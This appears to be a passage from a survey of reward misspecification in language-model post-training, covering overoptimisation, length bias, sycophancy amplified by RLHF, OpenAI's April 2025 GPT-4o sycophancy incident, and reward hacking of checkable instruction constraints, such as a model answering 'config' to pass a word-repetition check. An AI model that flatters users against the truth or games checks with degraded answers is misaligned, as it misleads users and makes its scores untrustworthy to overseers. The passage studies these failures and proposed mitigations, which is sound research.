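Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

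Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove in a simplified model that the true reward can rise by at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because comparisons can only help find the best of the answers they cover, and the best of a much larger set is usually only slightly better. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by just 38%. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of M, since going further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

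The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. However, a gold model can't reveal errors that it shares with the reward models trained on its labels, and a preference for length could be one of them.

### Rewarding length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the gain from preference training comes from longer answers. They used PPO to train 7-billion-weight models on three datasets: WebGPT, which has human judgements of long answers to questions; Stack, which has votes from a technical forum; and RLCD, which has preferences generated by a model. They then grouped the answers into 20-token length ranges and measured how much the reward had risen within each range.

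They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length. With L set to 156 tokens, a 156-token answer scores 1 and a 117-token answer scores 0.75. The table shows the results, with win rates against the supervised model.

| Dataset | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula |
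|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models. The judges were language models, which may also prefer long answers, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, taking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Training with the formula gave shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, but a higher win rate of 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive padding would take the model far from its original behaviour, so the model may have learned to add detail instead. Without the penalty, answers became longer, but the win rate fell to 53%.

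Their attempts to fix the problem had limited success. A stronger KL penalty and other changes to PPO often made answers shorter than standard PPO did, but still longer than the supervised model's. They also balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often. This removed most of the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

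The bias toward longer answers starts in the preference data. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examines 14 common preference datasets and finds that the chosen answers are generally longer than the rejected ones. Removing the whole effect would be a mistake, though, because people often want a thorough explanation, which takes more words (*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025).

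### Rewarding agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examines Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers for the source of this tendency. A statistical model with 23 features of the answers showed that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, all else being equal. A reward model trained on human preferences also favoured truthful answers, so the preference for agreement can conflict with the preference for truth.

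Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can turn a slight bias into a large change in behaviour. Suppose that 55% of the time, labellers prefer an answer that agrees with a false claim to one that corrects it. In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a reward gap of 0.2. If the model initially agrees with the claim 20% of the time and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the model that maximises reward minus the penalty agrees 65% of the time.

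One experiment measured how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. Each question was paired with 64 generated answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

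Labellers might prefer agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect the bias to be stronger when the labeller also wrote the prompt, but they did not test this.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), suggests that labellers' bias is uneven. The researchers distinguish appropriate agreement, such as confirming a correct fact, from agreement with claims that need correcting. They used a model to grade answers in three datasets of human preferences, then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

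| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore justified, and for invalid moral claims, people in one dataset slightly preferred less agreeable answers. The large figure for Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in many other ways. These findings don't rule out Shapira and colleagues' mechanism, since even a small bias can matter if training amplifies it.

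Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. For example, if agreeing answers always score 0.2 points higher, the penalty is 0.2. They did not train a model with the penalty. To use it, developers would need a reliable way to detect both false claims and agreement with them.

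### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

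The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects.

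Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. User tests were poorly suited to catching sycophancy because they measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release, even when user tests look good.

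### What post-training can take away

Post-training can also weaken abilities that the base model had, as InstructGPT's lower scores on academic tests showed. The Bloomberg study *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of 18 open models on 21 few-shot tasks. The post-trained version did worse for half of the models, including all the Llama-2 and Llama-3 models but none of the Llama-3.1 to 3.3 models.

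They recovered some of this ability without any training, by applying only part of the change that post-training had made to the weights:

W = W_base + λ(W_tuned − W_base)

If a weight is 0.30 in the base model and 0.38 after post-training, λ = 0.5 sets it to 0.34. They tried nine values of λ from 0 to 1. All 18 models got their best few-shot score with λ below 1, and for 17 of them that score beat those of both the base and the post-trained version. The table gives examples, with the change in AlpacaEval win rate compared to the post-trained version.

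| Model | Base | Post-trained | Best mixture | Best λ | Change in AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 points |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −10.0 points |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 points |

The mixtures that did best on few-shot tasks were worse at open-ended requests, but with some large models, a mixture can improve few-shot results with little loss on open-ended requests. With λ = 0.625, Llama-2 70B gained 5.9% on the few-shot tasks and lost at most 1% of its win rate, both in relative terms. The reported gains may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same tasks to choose λ and to measure the gains. They suggest that post-training makes models forget some knowledge or give long, conversational answers where a task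 needs a short one, but they did not test which matters more.

Post-trained models also rely less on what the prompt tells them. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models false statements such as "The capital of France is London", phrased in 19 ways. A model counted as following the context only if it then accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Post-trained models did so less often than base models, and large models less often than small ones. Commands like "Remember that London is the capital of France" were more persuasive than reports of what someone else believed.

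Resisting false statements is partly an improvement, but it could be a drawback when a user wants to explore a fictional world or supplies newer information than the model has. This resistance may seem to conflict with the evidence on sycophancy. The difference may arise because these are simple facts, which a model may know well. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, training has little agreement to amplify when a model is already confident of the right answer.

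### From a constraint to a reward

IFEval tests models on checkable constraints built from 25 templates. By mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion weights. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* therefore introduces IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

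The paper concludes that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. This is plausible, since developers often generate training data from the same templates. But IFBench's constraints are also deliberately difficult, so the gap between a model's scores on the two benchmarks doesn't reflect overfitting alone.

The programs that check these constraints can also supply a reward for reinforcement learning. One IFBench prompt asks what a certain Python function does and adds that the response should not repeat any word more than five times. The constraint comes from a template with a slot for the number. A checking program can split the response into words, count how often each occurs, and return 1 if no count is above five and 0 otherwise. If a request has several constraints, the reward can be the share that the response meets:

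r = (1/n) Σ v_i

Here n is the number of constraints, and v_i is 1 if the response meets constraint i and 0 if it doesn't. A response that meets two of three constraints gets a reward of 0.67. GRPO then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

Training on checkable constraints can work because many models already write compliant answers some of the time. *VerIF* (2025) tested two models without reinforcement learning on IFEval and found that they scored over 20% higher with 64 attempts at each prompt than with one. Reinforcement learning can make those successful attempts more common.

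*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* builds training prompts by combining existing requests with constraints from IFEval and from 29 new templates. It keeps a list of conflicting constraints to avoid putting them in the same prompt. Training with up to five or six constraints per request worked better than training with up to three, even though the test prompts have no more than three. Filling the templates with numbers from a wider range than the test's worked as well as using the test's range, and often better.

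The method raised the score of Tülu 3 8B, an open model already trained with DPO, from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. But its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* notes that the trained models tend to prioritize the constraint over the task when the two conflict, as in a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice.

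### Passing the check with a worse answer

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues measured this loss of quality more directly. They trained Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models on 95,373 prompts with constraints, using the Qwen3 models both with and without reasoning. The five versions' average IFBench score rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but the average quality of their answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

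Training on checkable constraints can make answers worse. Before training, the model answered the request about the Python function with a good explanation that met the constraint. After training, it answered only "config", which also met the constraint. The program gives both answers a reward of 1, but the one-word answer avoids the risk that a long explanation will use some common word a sixth time.

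Difficult constraints, which can make any answer worse, don't explain the whole decline in quality. Quality still fell by 1.26 points among responses that passed the check both before and after training, and by 2.05 points among those that passed only after training. It fell most for constraints on individual words, where answers also became much shorter.

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the reward leaves out. For a request x, a constraint c and an answer y,

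p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the answer meets the constraint, which the program checks. The second is the probability of the answer given the request without the constraint. The answer "config" scores high on the first factor but low on the second, because it would be a strange reply to a request for an explanation.

Rewarding the second factor directly caused a different problem. Very predictable text has a high probability, so a small Qwen3 model learned to repeat itself. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

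The correction that Yoon and colleagues propose, called CALIF, rewards answers whose probability lies within a normal range. Before training, the original model writes one answer to the request with the constraint and one without it. The software then calculates the average log probability per token of both answers, given the request alone. These two values are the lower and upper limits for that prompt:

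- Below the lower limit, an answer gets only the reward from the program.
- Between the limits, it gets an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint.
- Above the upper limit, it gets 0.

Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.9, and three answers all meet the constraint. An abrupt answer with an average of −5 gets a reward of 1, a normal one with −1.2 gets 1.1, and a repetitive one with −0.4 gets 0. The abrupt answer still earns most of the reward, but the normal one now earns slightly more.

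With CALIF, the average IFBench score rose to 34.64 and quality was 4.59, slightly above its level before training. CALIF therefore keeps a little over 40% of the gain in constraint satisfaction without the loss of quality. When the KL penalty was instead made strong enough to restore the small Qwen3 model's quality, that model's IFBench score rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, compared with 28.78 for CALIF.

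CALIF relies on the original model answering the request well, since it treats that model's usual answers as the standard. The experiments covered models with up to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how well CALIF would work on the largest models.

### Judges, rankings and written criteria

Another way to protect quality is to have a model judge it during training. Yoon and colleagues tested this by replacing CALIF's bonus with a bonus for answers that a judging model scored above a threshold. The judge was either the original version of the model being trained or a stronger model with 30 billion parameters.

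| Bonus | Tülu 3 8B, IFBench | Tülu 3 8B, quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning, IFBench | Qwen3-4B with reasoning, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Original model as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Stronger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 41.00 | 5.32 |

The stronger judge gave the best quality scores for both models, and CALIF gave the best constraint scores. The quality scores may somewhat favour training with judges, because the researchers used the same judging instructions in training and in the test. Judges also make training more expensive, because they have to score every answer.

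When developers add two rewards together, a high score on one can make up for a failure on the other. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one and using a learned preference score only to order answers within each group. With six answers, the advantages run from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst in equal steps. If three answers are correct, an incorrect one gets at most −0.4, however high its preference score.

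On medical questions, this raised average accuracy to 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for training on correctness and format alone. Pronesti and colleagues tested it on medicine and mathematics but not on constraints like those in IFBench. On those constraints, the rule would rank a full explanation above "config" if the explanation passed the check. But it would also rank "config" above an excellent explanation that failed the check because it used one word six times.

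Rubrics, or written grading criteria, can reward partial success. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, used them to train a model at the investment company Vanguard to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 examples and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the user's intent, and a judging model scored each rewritten query from 0 to 2 on each criterion. The researchers combined these scores with an automatic measure of the search results.

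More detailed scores help because GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, all eight attempts will fail 43% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them under a pass-or-fail reward. In the experiment, the combined reward gave different scores within 44% of groups of answers, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. Search quality, measured by how well the right documents appeared in the top three results, improved by up to 6%.

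Criteria can also reward the wrong behaviour, especially if a model writes them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into criteria, then trained a small Llama model on them. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with criteria that played these values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows a possible risk rather than a typical result.

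### What the scores of leading models leave out

IFEval no longer separates the best models, so current comparisons often use IFBench. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points, and small differences between models may be due to chance.

A model can also score well on constraints and still answer poorly. When Yoon and colleagues tested leading models in late 2026, those that met more of IFBench's constraints tended to give worse answers. The models they also tested without the constraints all answered the same requests well, but adding the constraints lowered quality most in those with the highest IFBench scores. Models whose developers had used reinforcement learning for instruction following, such as DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, tended to have high constraint scores but low answer quality.

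This comparison can't prove that the training caused the difference, because the models differ in many other ways. Three pairs of Olmo 3 models allow a closer comparison. In each pair, the version with reinforcement learning met more constraints than the DPO version it started from, but gave worse answers. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so training on constraints may not be the only cause.

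Several developers report only the constraint score from IFBench as their measure of instruction following. That score doesn't show whether a model's answer is true, corrects a user's mistake, or follows the user's unstated wishes.
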